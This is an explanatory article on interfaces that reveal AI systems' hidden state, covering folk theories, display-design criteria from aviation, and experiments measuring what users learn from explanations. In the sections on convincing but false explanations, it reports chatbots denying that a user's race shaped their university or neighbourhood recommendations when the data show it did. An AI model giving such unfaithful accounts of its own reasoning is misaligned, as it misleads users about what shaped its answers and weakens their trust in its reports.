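# Interfaces that show users the hidden state of AI systems

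## What is hidden in an AI system and how users guess at it

An AI system's behaviour depends on many things that its users normally cannot see. A chatbot such as ChatGPT shows a text box and its replies, but each reply also depends on instructions from the company that runs the product, an enormous number of intermediate calculations, and sometimes stored notes about the user. Researchers have built interfaces that show some of this hidden material and tested what users learn from it.

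A request for university advice shows what such an interface might reveal. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a high-school student who asks a chatbot where to apply. When the student gives no personal background, the chatbot recommends prestigious universities that historically admitted mostly white students. When the student mentions being Black, the list leans towards historically Black colleges and universities, and a student who volunteers that fact may well want it to count. In another version, the student doesn't mention race, only volunteer work for an organisation that mostly serves Black communities in big cities, and the recommendations still shift. If the student then asks whether race influenced the recommendations, the chatbot's answer obscures that it did.

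The student sees a reasonable list of universities, but not the list the chatbot would have given without the remark about volunteering. The effect was modest in the seven consumer chatbots from 2024 that Kantharuban and colleagues examined. Hints about race changed the recommendations less than plain statements did, and dialect alone barely changed them. But clues to identity also affect answers where more is at stake. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that two openly available models, Llama3 and Qwen3, gave different medical, legal and salary answers to people of different ethnicity and gender, when the only clue to identity was an earlier conversation.

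The chatbot's guess about the student is an example of hidden state, which is anything inside an AI system that affects its behaviour and that the ordinary interface does not show. A display is the part of an interface that shows the user hidden state or a summary of it.

### How a language model produces a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, which continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. A decoding rule then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token or by drawing at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. With random draws, the same question can produce different replies even though nothing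 in the system has changed.

The sequence holds more than the user's latest message. The product usually places a system prompt at the front, a block of instructions that sets the model's role, tone and limits. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, along with any documents the product has looked up. Everything in the sequence can influence every later token, so the student's remark about volunteering can affect the list of universities whether or not the student thought it relevant.

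The model turns input tokens into output probabilities by passing them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers called activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model in which each of these vectors has 5,120 entries. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same throughout a conversation.

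A person who read through 5,120 numbers would learn nothing from them. Vectors do allow arithmetic, though, and arithmetic can bring out a pattern. Suppose a researcher runs a model on two conversations that match except for a hint, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and subtracts one vector from the other:

ΔA = A(with the hint) − A(without the hint)

The resulting difference vector represents what the hint changed inside the model. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) computed this vector for five small open models that were recommending films. When hints clearly changed the recommendations, longer vectors tended to go with bigger changes. They point out that users of such a model cannot see the signal, contest it or opt out.

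### The main kinds of hidden state

Some hidden state is ordinary text in a database. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three things that people group together as a chatbot's memory. The weights hold a compressed, lossy trace of the training data. The current sequence of tokens, which has a limited length, serves as working memory. Outside the model, the product may keep logs, user profiles and documents, and software inserts selected pieces into later prompts. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes two such arrangements, one that adds summaries of past conversations to the system prompt and another that adds a persona drawn from a survey. A company could show either text on a settings page, where the user could read and correct it.

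Guesses that exist only in activations are harder to inspect because they aren't written down as text. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, give the example of a user who introduces himself as a man, then talks about clothing design and other hobbies stereotypically associated with women. The model then treats him as a woman. A settings page listing what he had said about himself could be accurate and still omit the guess that was shaping the model's replies to him.

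Confidence is hidden because the model computes probabilities for many candidate tokens at each step, but the interface prints only one. A word that was slightly more probable than the alternatives looks the same on the screen as a word that was far more probable. The probability of a word is also different from the likelihood that a claim is true, so a display of confidence has to make clear which it shows. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer. Some products print the trace, some summarise it and others leave it out.

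The last kind of hidden state belongs to agents, systems that act as well as answer. The software around the model runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the next input, so one request can set off a long chain of steps. The user may never see the plan or most of the actions. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give an example in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. A .gitignore file lists the files that a programmer's version-control tool should leave out. A programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read those files may let it send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company.

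### Mental models and folk theories

The programmer in that example is acting on a mental model, a picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two depths of mental model. Functional models cover how to use a system, and structural models cover how and why it works. Many people who use a computer every day have only a functional model of it. They have no idea what to do when it will not switch on, because daily use has not taught them about the parts that might have failed.

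The student asking about universities needs only functional knowledge to type a question, add a budget and ask for more options. But that knowledge gives the student no reason to suspect that the remark about volunteering affected the list. Someone with structural knowledge, who knows that the whole conversation feeds into each reply, could suspect the remark and test it by opening a new chat, leaving the remark out and comparing the two lists. This does not require knowing about vectors.

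Most users are never told how an AI system is structured, so they guess from its outputs. Researchers call the result a folk theory, an informal explanation, often partial and unspoken, that guides how people act towards a technology. The term doesn't imply a lack of education, and Lin notes that researchers can hold folk theories alongside technical ones. Two of the theories in Lin's catalogue contradict each other. In one, a chatbot learns from every conversation and remembers everything about its user. In the other, it remembers nothing, and the interface creates any appearance of continuity. Each theory has some truth for one layer of memory but is wrong when applied to the whole product.

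Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They formed their theories sometimes by inferring a general rule from the pictures and sometimes by applying a prior belief to them. They also attributed various mental states to the model. Limited vocabulary may be part of the reason. Interviewees in *Where Information Comes From*, a Center for News, Technology & Innovation study conducted in the United States and India, had no clear words for how a chatbot processes information and fell back on "thinking" and "reading".

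People who see an AI system as an agent readily attribute intentions to it. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) took flattering replies as attempts by the system to persuade them, and these interpretations affected whether people blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Users' prior knowledge also affects how they interpret replies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) recounts work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background or long experience of chatbots took nonsensical replies as errors and carried on, while novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord and found them uncanny.

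Users also form folk theories about where their personal data goes. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people start a hotel booking through two chatbots and draw the path of their information. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT passed the request to the travel company Expedia. The participants drew simpler and more uniform pictures of the arrangement between ChatGPT and Expedia, and they trusted it more. Users can thus trust a system more even when their picture of it is simpler, which is a reason to be wary of treating trust as a sign of understanding.

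Each of these theories can fit what the user has seen. The chatbot could have chosen the student's list by grades, fame, race or chance. To tell these apart, the student would have to repeat the request several times with one detail changed, because random decoding also changes the list. Even contradictory evidence may not change the student's mind, since Kulesza and colleagues warn that mental models can be surprisingly hard to shift once people have built them.

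### Explanations that are convincing and false

Users can ask the chatbot to explain its output, but the usefulness of the answer depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the process that produced the output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, an explanation that the list of universities was based on test scores, budget and preferred climate would sound just as plausible if the remark about volunteering had determined half the list.

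The way a model produces text does not guarantee that its explanation of an answer matches how it produced that answer. When the student asks whether race played a part, the model generates another reply token by token, from a sequence that now includes the list and the question. It may produce a polite denial because that is a likely continuation. Chen and colleagues call such self-explanations superficially convincing but spurious, and they built a dashboard, TalkTuner, to read the model's representation of its user from its activations instead.

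Users cannot tell whether a denial is false by reading it more closely, so it has to be checked against evidence outside the text. Kantharuban and colleagues reasoned that if the denials were true, recommendations that came with a denial should resemble those given to people who had revealed nothing about themselves. The recommendations differed. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods to Black users and its follow-up reply did not acknowledge race, Black residents made up 17.1 per cent of those neighbourhoods on average, against 12.5 per cent when the request held no sign of identity. Because these are averages over many requests, they show that the denials were unreliable as a group, but not whether any particular denial was false.

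An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from logic, soundness and completeness, to describe explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). If race mattered, a reply that denies it is unsound. A reply that lists only test scores and budget, which also counted, is sound but incomplete, and it too leaves the student believing that race didn't matter.

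A simplified explanation can match an AI system's outputs without describing how the system produces them. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and energy. For one version of the explanation, they trained a single tree to reproduce the combined predictions and showed listeners that tree. It could match the recommender on most songs while describing a procedure that the recommender never ran. For some purposes, an explanation that only matches the outputs may be all that a user needs.

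### Three questions about any display

*Beware the Rationalization Trap* lists the usual aims of an explanation, which are to describe the model's behaviour faithfully and to increase users' understanding and trust. An explanation can achieve one of these aims without the others, so it helps to ask separately whether a display is true of the system, whether the user understands it, and whether the user then predicts the system's behaviour, or judges its outputs, better than before.

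Suppose the student's chatbot had a panel that read "Inferred race: Black, 80%". The panel would be accurate if it matched what the model represents, even if the model had guessed the student's race wrong. It would help explain the list only if that representation had also influenced the list. Yan and colleagues point out that reading an attribute from a model's activations shows that the attribute can be decoded, but doesn't show whether the model used it.

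How well users understand a panel depends on what they already know as well as on what it shows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to colleagues. A student who doesn't know what activations are might mistake the panel for a stored profile and delete every saved memory in the settings. The guess shown on the panel would return as soon as the model processed the same conversation again.

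To test whether the panel helps, a researcher can ask the student to predict how the list would change without the remark about volunteering, or to pick out the recommendations that deserve a second look. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend asking people to predict what a system will decide and interviewing them afterwards. Whether people liked an explanation is a different question, so Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) assess satisfaction separately from users' mental models. The answers to the three questions need not agree. The single decision tree in the music recommender misrepresents the process, yet a listener who studied it might predict the next song quite well. The student who deleted the saved memories saw an accurate panel but would predict the next list wrongly.

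## Which variables an interface must show

The panel that read "Inferred race: Black, 80%" showed one variable out of thousands, so somebody had to choose which one to show. In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani, then at NASA, and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, developed a formal method for making such choices. They studied cockpits and other automated controls, but their reasoning applies to any system whose states a designer can list.

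### Grouping the states of a machine

Degani and Heymann describe a system as a state machine, a set of states and rules for moving between them. Each state specifies the value of every variable that affects what the system does next. The user triggers some moves, for example by pressing a button, and the system makes others by itself.

A display usually shows less than the full state, so several states look the same to the user. In effect the display sorts the states into groups, with one screen for each group. Write h(s) for the screen that appears in state s, and T(s, a) for the state that follows when the user takes action a in state s. Two states s and t may share a screen only if, for every action a,

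h(T(s, a)) = h(T(t, a)).

If this holds for every pair of states that share a screen, a user who knows the rules can predict the next screen from the current one. The next two states also share a screen, so the same condition applies to them and the user can predict the screen after that.

A blank screen would pass this test, since every action leads to another blank screen. The designer therefore has to add a second requirement, which comes from the user's task: states that differ in a way that matters to the task must never share a screen. With both requirements in place, the designer can find the smallest adequate display step by step:

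1. Start with the coarsest grouping that the task allows.
2. Look for a group in which the same action leads some states to one screen and other states to a different screen.
3. Split that group, and check all the groups again, because a split can expose a problem elsewhere.

The splitting has to end because the number of states is finite. The interface can leave out any variable that doesn't help to tell the final groups apart. Computer scientists use much the same procedure to remove redundant states from automata. Degani and Heymann's algorithm is more elaborate, partly because it has to deal with changes the machine makes without the user.

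Their main example is a vehicle with a semi-automatic transmission. The driver moves a lever up or down to choose a low, medium or high speed range, and the transmission shifts by itself within each range, which gives eight internal states. A dashboard that shows only the range is not enough. The low range has three internal states, and pushing the lever leads to medium from two of them and to high from the third. A driver who sees only "low" cannot tell which will happen, so the dashboard has to distinguish the third state from the other two.

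Pilots face the same difficulty with autopilots, and aviation researchers call it mode confusion. The same control can do different things in different autopilot modes, so a pilot who is mistaken about the current mode, or about what will trigger the next one, may take an action that would have been right in another mode. In one autopilot that Degani and Heymann analysed, the same change to the altitude setting could lead to different modes, depending on a value that the cockpit did not display. Accident reports can make such events look like lapses of attention. The criterion helps check this, because a more attentive pilot could have noticed the difference only if the screens differed.

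In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied formal models to two fatal crashes in which the crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic system called MCAS. Boeing had designed MCAS so that the new aircraft would pitch like the older 737NG and its control column would feel the same. The system was meant to make two different aircraft seem the same to the pilot, which by Degani and Heymann's criterion is harmless only as long as both also respond in the same way to everything the pilot does.

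### An assistant with two hidden variables

The same test works on a simple chatbot. Suppose an assistant has a memory setting, which is on or off, and runs on one of two servers. Each request goes to whichever server did not handle the last one. The user mentioned a peanut allergy some weeks ago and now asks for a dinner recipe. The assistant can be in four states:

| Memory | Server | Reply to the request | State afterwards |
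|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | A recipe without peanuts | On, server 2 |
| On | 2 | A recipe without peanuts | On, server 1 |
| Off | 1 | A recipe that may contain peanuts | Off, server 2 |
| Off | 2 | A recipe that may contain peanuts | Off, server 1 |

If the interface shows neither variable, all four states share one screen. The same request then produces a safe recipe in two states and possibly a dangerous one in the other two, so the designer has to split the states into two groups by memory setting. Within each group, both states give the same reply to a request and lead to a state in the same group. Pressing the memory switch always leads to the other group. Two screens are therefore enough. The server number changes with every request, but the user doesn't need to see it.

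A hidden variable can also cause harm later. For a new user who has told the assistant nothing, the first recipe would be the same with memory on or off. The recipes would differ only after the user had mentioned the allergy, opened a new chat and asked again. The procedure therefore keeps checking the groups after the next reply.

Suppose now that server 2 runs older software that cannot open attached files. The server now matters to anyone who attaches a file, but the screen still doesn't have to show its number. A line that read "Attachments unavailable" would be enough, however many old servers the company had. An engineer tracking down slow replies might need the number itself. The variables an interface must show depend on what the user can do and is trying to achieve.

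When decoding is random, the designer can't require identical replies from states that look the same on screen. The designer can instead require that those states give each kind of visible outcome with the same probability. For example, if memory is on, the chance of a recipe with peanuts should be close to zero on either server.

### Why the method fails for neural networks

A designer can check four states by hand, and a computer can check millions, but a language model's activations have far too many possible states for either to check. Even if each of the 5,120 entries in one of LLaMa2Chat-13B's vectors could only be high or low, that vector could take 2^5120 values, or about 10^1541. The user's possible actions are also too many to list, since the user can type anything.

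Faster computers would not remove the difficulty, because almost any change in the activations slightly changes the probability of some next token. Under a strict reading of the criterion, hardly any two states could share a screen, and the display would have to show nearly everything. The designer could ignore small differences, but then the groups of states would no longer be well defined, since state A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. Someone would have to choose where to divide the states, and the original method provides no mathematical basis for that choice.

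The variables may also have no names. In the transmission, every state corresponds to something a driver could learn to recognise. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. One remedy they mention is to train the machine to translate its representations into terms agreed with its users. That translation can be wrong or partial, a kind of error that a transmission's dashboard doesn't have.

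The method remains useful for the ordinary software around a model. The memory switch, the model version, the system prompt and the list of files that a coding agent may read each have few enough settings that a company could check whether two settings that make the system behave differently look the same on the screen. The programmer with the .gitignore file needed to know one of these settings. For the activations, researchers instead choose a few summaries they hope will be useful, such as a trait score, which expresses how strongly a model leans towards a trait like flattery. They can't prove that such a summary is sufficient, so they have to test it on people.

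### Surfaces that hide structure and surfaces that teach it

Degani and Heymann assume that the user already knows the machine's rules. Most chatbot users have to learn the rules from what they see, and some interfaces make that much easier than others. Wardrip-Fruin's *Three Play Effects*, a paper for a 2007 digital humanities conference, names three relations between what a system shows and how it works, each after an old program.

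The Eliza effect occurs when a simple system seems complex. Joseph Weizenbaum's mid-1960s program Eliza imitated a therapist. It looked for keywords in the user's last statement, cut the statement into pieces and reused some of them in a question. Many people took the dialogue as evidence of sophisticated machinery, and some thought at first that the program could understand any human language. The illusion seldom survived longer use, because people could type whatever they liked and soon typed things that exposed the tricks. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) observes in *EP 8.1*, a chapter section from a book draft, that a designer could preserve the illusion only by severely limiting what people can do, for instance by having the "therapist" answer only yes or no.

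Tale-Spin, James Meehan's 1976 story generator, has the opposite problem. Its characters form goals and plans and work out the consequences of different actions. In one story a hungry bear, Arthur, asks a bird named George where to find honey. George considers possible worlds in which Arthur believes different answers, draws four inferences, follows up each one, and finds that none of these worlds would make him happier or less happy. He then decides to answer, and his personality leads him to lie. The printed stories leave out this reasoning. In a similar story that Wardrip-Fruin (2008) quotes in *EP 5.4*, the program prints a character's question and then only that "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom." A reader might think the program picked the lie at random.

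Tale-Spin fails the state-machine criterion in the same way as the dashboard. When the question comes, the page looks the same whether the bird is about to lie or tell the truth. Users couldn't discover the difference by experiment either, because the program accepted only choices from a menu. When the surface makes a system seem simpler than it is and users can do nothing to correct that impression, Wardrip-Fruin calls it the Tale-Spin effect. To solve the problem, the program would have had to store the inferences from its planning stage and turn them into a summary worth reading. Printing more of its state would not have been enough, because the surface text was already full of dull detail, such as lists of which characters knew where others were.

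The third case is SimCity, the city-building game Will Wright released in 1989. A status bar tells the player what the city needs next, map views show pollution, crime and traffic, and a player who ignores heavy traffic gets increasingly insistent warnings. To find out why one commercial district is thriving and another is empty, the player changes something and watches. Wardrip-Fruin quotes Wright as describing play as an attempt to "reverse engineer the simulation". Wright doesn't put the thousands of variables on the screen, since players would be lost. He begins with a familiar metaphor, a city, which may give players the wrong mental model but lets them start. The things they see on the screen correspond to things inside the program, so players can use the results of their mistakes to correct that model. Few players learn enough to rebuild the game, but those who get far have a working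 understanding of how it behaves.

These are interpretations of three programs, and Wardrip-Fruin did not test players' understanding. They do show that a user can find a hidden variable by acting on the system and comparing the results, which the formal method leaves out. The chatbot that recommended universities has an uninformative surface, like Tale-Spin, but the student could experiment with it, as with SimCity. Its random replies make it much slower to learn from than SimCity's traffic.

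### What people learn when a display shows more

Three sets of experiments measured what users learned when researchers showed them more information. All three used systems much simpler than a language model, so the researchers knew exactly how each system worked and could mark users' answers right or wrong.

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) studied a system that used a person's body temperature, heart rate and pace to decide whether the person was exercising. More than 200 participants saw examples of its decisions, and each group got a different kind of explanation, or none. A "why" explanation gave the conditions that had produced the decision, such as heart rate and pace both passing certain levels. A "why not" explanation gave the conditions that had ruled out the other decision. The participants then took a test on how the system worked.

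People who received "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who received "why not" explanations understood it less well but still performed adequately. Every group could see the readings, so the benefit of "why" came from showing how the readings led to the decision. Putting the right variable on the screen may therefore not be enough, because a heart rate of 120 means little to someone who doesn't know what the system does with it. The study also shows that users can learn different amounts from two explanations built from the same rules.

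Kulesza and colleagues used their music recommender to examine how much explanation an interface should give. They varied soundness by explaining the song choices with the real set of decision trees, with the single tree that approximated it, or with a crude rule that used only one feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness by including or omitting an overview of the process, the system's certainty about each song, and up to 15 of the listeners with similar tastes whose habits had guided the choice of artists.

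Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had picked them. The researchers counted correct statements, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They had expected explanations with medium soundness and medium completeness to work best, as a compromise between detail and simplicity, but most people who received those explanations scored near the bottom. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, and the best individual score was 8.4.

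Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. Participants in the two groups with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. High soundness without completeness produced some of the worst mental models. People given the detailed sheets about individual songs focused on them and looked at the overview about half as often as people given the crude rule. They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often.

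The crude rule's drawback was different: some listeners could see that loudness alone was an unlikely reason for song after song, and the three lowest scores for trust in the explanations came from the group shown this rule. That group still had the second-highest average score for their mental models. Trust did not match understanding here, just as it did not when people drew the paths of their hotel bookings.

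Not every added variable was useful. Only two participants mentioned the certainty figure, once each. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used lyrics. Evidently, listing a system's inputs doesn't stop people from assuming it has others. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that the second guards against false conclusions people might draw from the first.

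Each group had about four people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Kulesza and colleagues presented the work as a qualitative study. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of exactly how much a complete explanation helps. Participants also spent up to two hours with paper sheets and a researcher beside them, far more attention than most people would give to a panel next to a chat window.

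*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger test, with 3,800 participants over four experiments. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Half the designs used a model with two features, and half used a model with eight, such as floor area, bathrooms and distance from the subway. Some participants saw a clear model, with its internal workings on the screen, and others saw a black box. The researchers constrained the models to give the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

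In the first experiment, each participant saw twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, a task called forward simulation. They then saw the model's actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with features such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model made large errors on them. Participants always saw all eight features of an apartment, even if the model used only two, so they could in principle notice something that the model didn't take into account.

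People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow the model more closely on the ordinary apartments, where this would have improved their estimates. On the odd apartments, people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes than people who saw a black box. The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the United States as a whole and had similar results.

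The remaining experiments suggest that the weights on the screen drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the third, participants estimated the price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model did not appear. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and some participants got a message that pointed out the odd apartments as possible outliers. The clear model again made people worse at catching mistakes, but only when they did not get the message, which probably brought their attention back to the apartment. A later analysis of the first two experiments is consistent with this explanation. People who saw the clear model with eight features, the fullest display, were the worst at guessing its predictions, and their own estimates were less accurate than other people's.

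This seriously limits what meeting the state-machine criterion can achieve. A clear model with two features gives users everything they need to work out its prediction, so the display could hardly show the system better. But users need knowledge about apartments to notice that three bathrooms don't fit into 726 square feet, and the display didn't provide any. Designers may need to show different things to help users catch the system's errors than to help them predict its output.

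Reducing the number of variables doesn't help with every task. Fewer features make a model easier to simulate, as the apartment experiments showed. But *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two models using lists of the features with the most influence on each model's output, and the number of features listed made no detectable difference (estimated effect 0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.06).

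A designer can also keep the detail but change when it appears. Kulesza and colleagues suggested letting users move from a concrete explanation of one song to a more abstract overview when they wanted it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested a version of this idea, called progressive disclosure, on explanations of an AI system's training data. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a short summary. When participants could open the same detail step by step, they took in much more of it and reported about as much mental effort as people who read only a summary. Users still preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable to use.

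## How to measure what users learn from a display

People preferred short summaries of the training data to other explanations, but learned less from the summaries. A researcher who asked only which explanation people liked would therefore have chosen the one that taught them less. Two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same display, so whether it seems to work depends on which one the researcher uses.

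### Asking users what they think

The easiest method is a questionnaire. Participants rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a five- or seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some questionnaires include a few negatively worded statements so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high trust score. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used such a questionnaire for a system that suggests which settings to try next, and trust rose whether the explanation consisted of rules, a picture or text.

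A trust rating can measure whether people are willing to rely on a system, but not whether they should. If the system is often wrong, a rise in trust may do harm. For this reason, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) combined trust ratings with eight problems, four of which the AI had answered wrongly.

Another weakness of ratings of understanding is that people can't easily notice what they have failed to understand. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of single decisions rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

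### Predicting what the system will do

The apartment experiments used forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a new input. An improvement in their predictions suggests that the display taught them something about the system's behaviour. But people can also predict well without learning anything about the system. If a chatbot gets most arithmetic questions right, anyone who knows arithmetic can predict most of its answers.

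In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a change to the input, such as leaving out a remark about volunteering. This comes closer to testing whether the participant knows what caused the output, because they have to know whether the remark affected it. But a participant who always answers "no change" will still score well if most changes have no effect.

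Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests of both kinds to close such loopholes. Their participants were 32 students, and the systems were two small neural networks. One classed film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the outputs without explanations, and later predicted the same outputs again with the help of explanations. The design had four safeguards:

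- In the forward test, the explanations covered different examples from the test items, because many explanations include the model's output and would give the answer away.
- The comparison was with students' predictions after seeing the same examples unexplained, since examples alone can teach people a good deal.
- The networks were right on half the items and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true answer would score no better than chance.
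- Students had to answer every item. Otherwise, an explanation that applied to only a few cases could have looked better than it was.

Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped anywhere. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a short list of weighted features, raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, plus or minus 9. A method that showed a similar known example raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, with a similar margin of error. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings for showing the reasons behind a prediction but did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly predicted better, although the margins of error were too wide to rule it out.

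One failure shows why counterfactual questions are hard. The network classified a review as positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict how the network would classify the changed one. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students correctly predicted the switch to negative in only 7 of 13 responses.

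Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The choice of questions mattered more. Before seeing any explanation, people were right 76 per cent of the time when the new question added a supporting fact to the old one, but only 36 per cent of the time when it reversed an assumption. A study that used only easy questions would therefore leave little room for explanations to improve accuracy.

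Right-or-wrong scoring also works badly when a system has many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares. A random guess is right one time in 36, and even someone with a fairly good mental model may miss most moves. They propose giving partial credit based on the values the agent assigns to the possible moves. Suppose the agent gives 0.90 to the square it chooses, 0.88 to a second and 0.10 to a third. A participant who predicted the second square was nearly right, but right-or-wrong scoring gives that answer no more credit than the third. Chatbots don't have a short list of possible replies to score this way, so a researcher has to ask a narrower question, such as whether the student's list will include a historically Black university.

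Testing people is expensive, so some researchers use language models as stand-ins for users, but a display that helps a simulated user may do little for a real one. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that on several datasets, a stand-in that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories predicted another system's outputs more than 70 per cent of the time. Adding explanations usually made little difference. When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that revealed them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak stand-ins but misled strong ones. Hong and Roth found that a model's yes-or-no predictions matched those of their human participants only about 60 per cent of the time.

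Prediction tests show how well a user's mental model works, but not what is in it. Other methods include interviews, thinking aloud, drawing and card sorting. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to find out what users' mental models contain, and concluded that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. In their workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues warn that results are hard to compare because each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is. For example, a drawing of where hotel-booking data goes doesn't measure the same thing as a set of predictions about the next song. Combining predictions with interviews, as Mueller and colleagues recommend, at least lets a researcher notice when someone predicts correctly for the wrong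 reason.

### Rating a trait

If a display shows how strongly a chatbot leans towards a trait such as flattery, researchers can ask users to rate the trait themselves. Rating error is the gap between those ratings and a reference value. A common way to summarise it is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (rᵢ − gᵢ)²]

Here rᵢ is the user's rating of reply i, gᵢ is the reference value and N is the number of replies. Squaring the gaps makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

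Suppose the reference values for four replies are 30, 50, 60 and 80. One user rates them 20, 40, 50 and 70, always 10 points too low but following every rise. Another rates them 30, 50, 60 and 60, getting the first three right but missing the final rise. Both have an RMSE of 10. If the display is meant to warn people when a chatbot's behaviour changes, only the first user has learned to notice those changes. Researchers can tell the two apart by also checking whether the ratings rise and fall with the reference values.

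### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Users often need to decide whether to accept an answer, and for that they need discrimination, the ability to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Two rates describe it:

Hit rate H = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

False-alarm rate F = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Suppose a user judges 20 answers from a chatbot, 10 of them right, first without a display and then, on similar questions, with one.

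| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All answers accepted | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 6 + 5 = 11 of 20 | 8 + 3 = 11 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A judgement is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With the display, the user accepts four more answers, two right and two wrong, so the number of correct judgements stays at 11. The user has become more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A study that counted only acceptances would report a rise of more than a third, and one that counted only right answers accepted would report a clear benefit.

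Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two things. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, d′, and for the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

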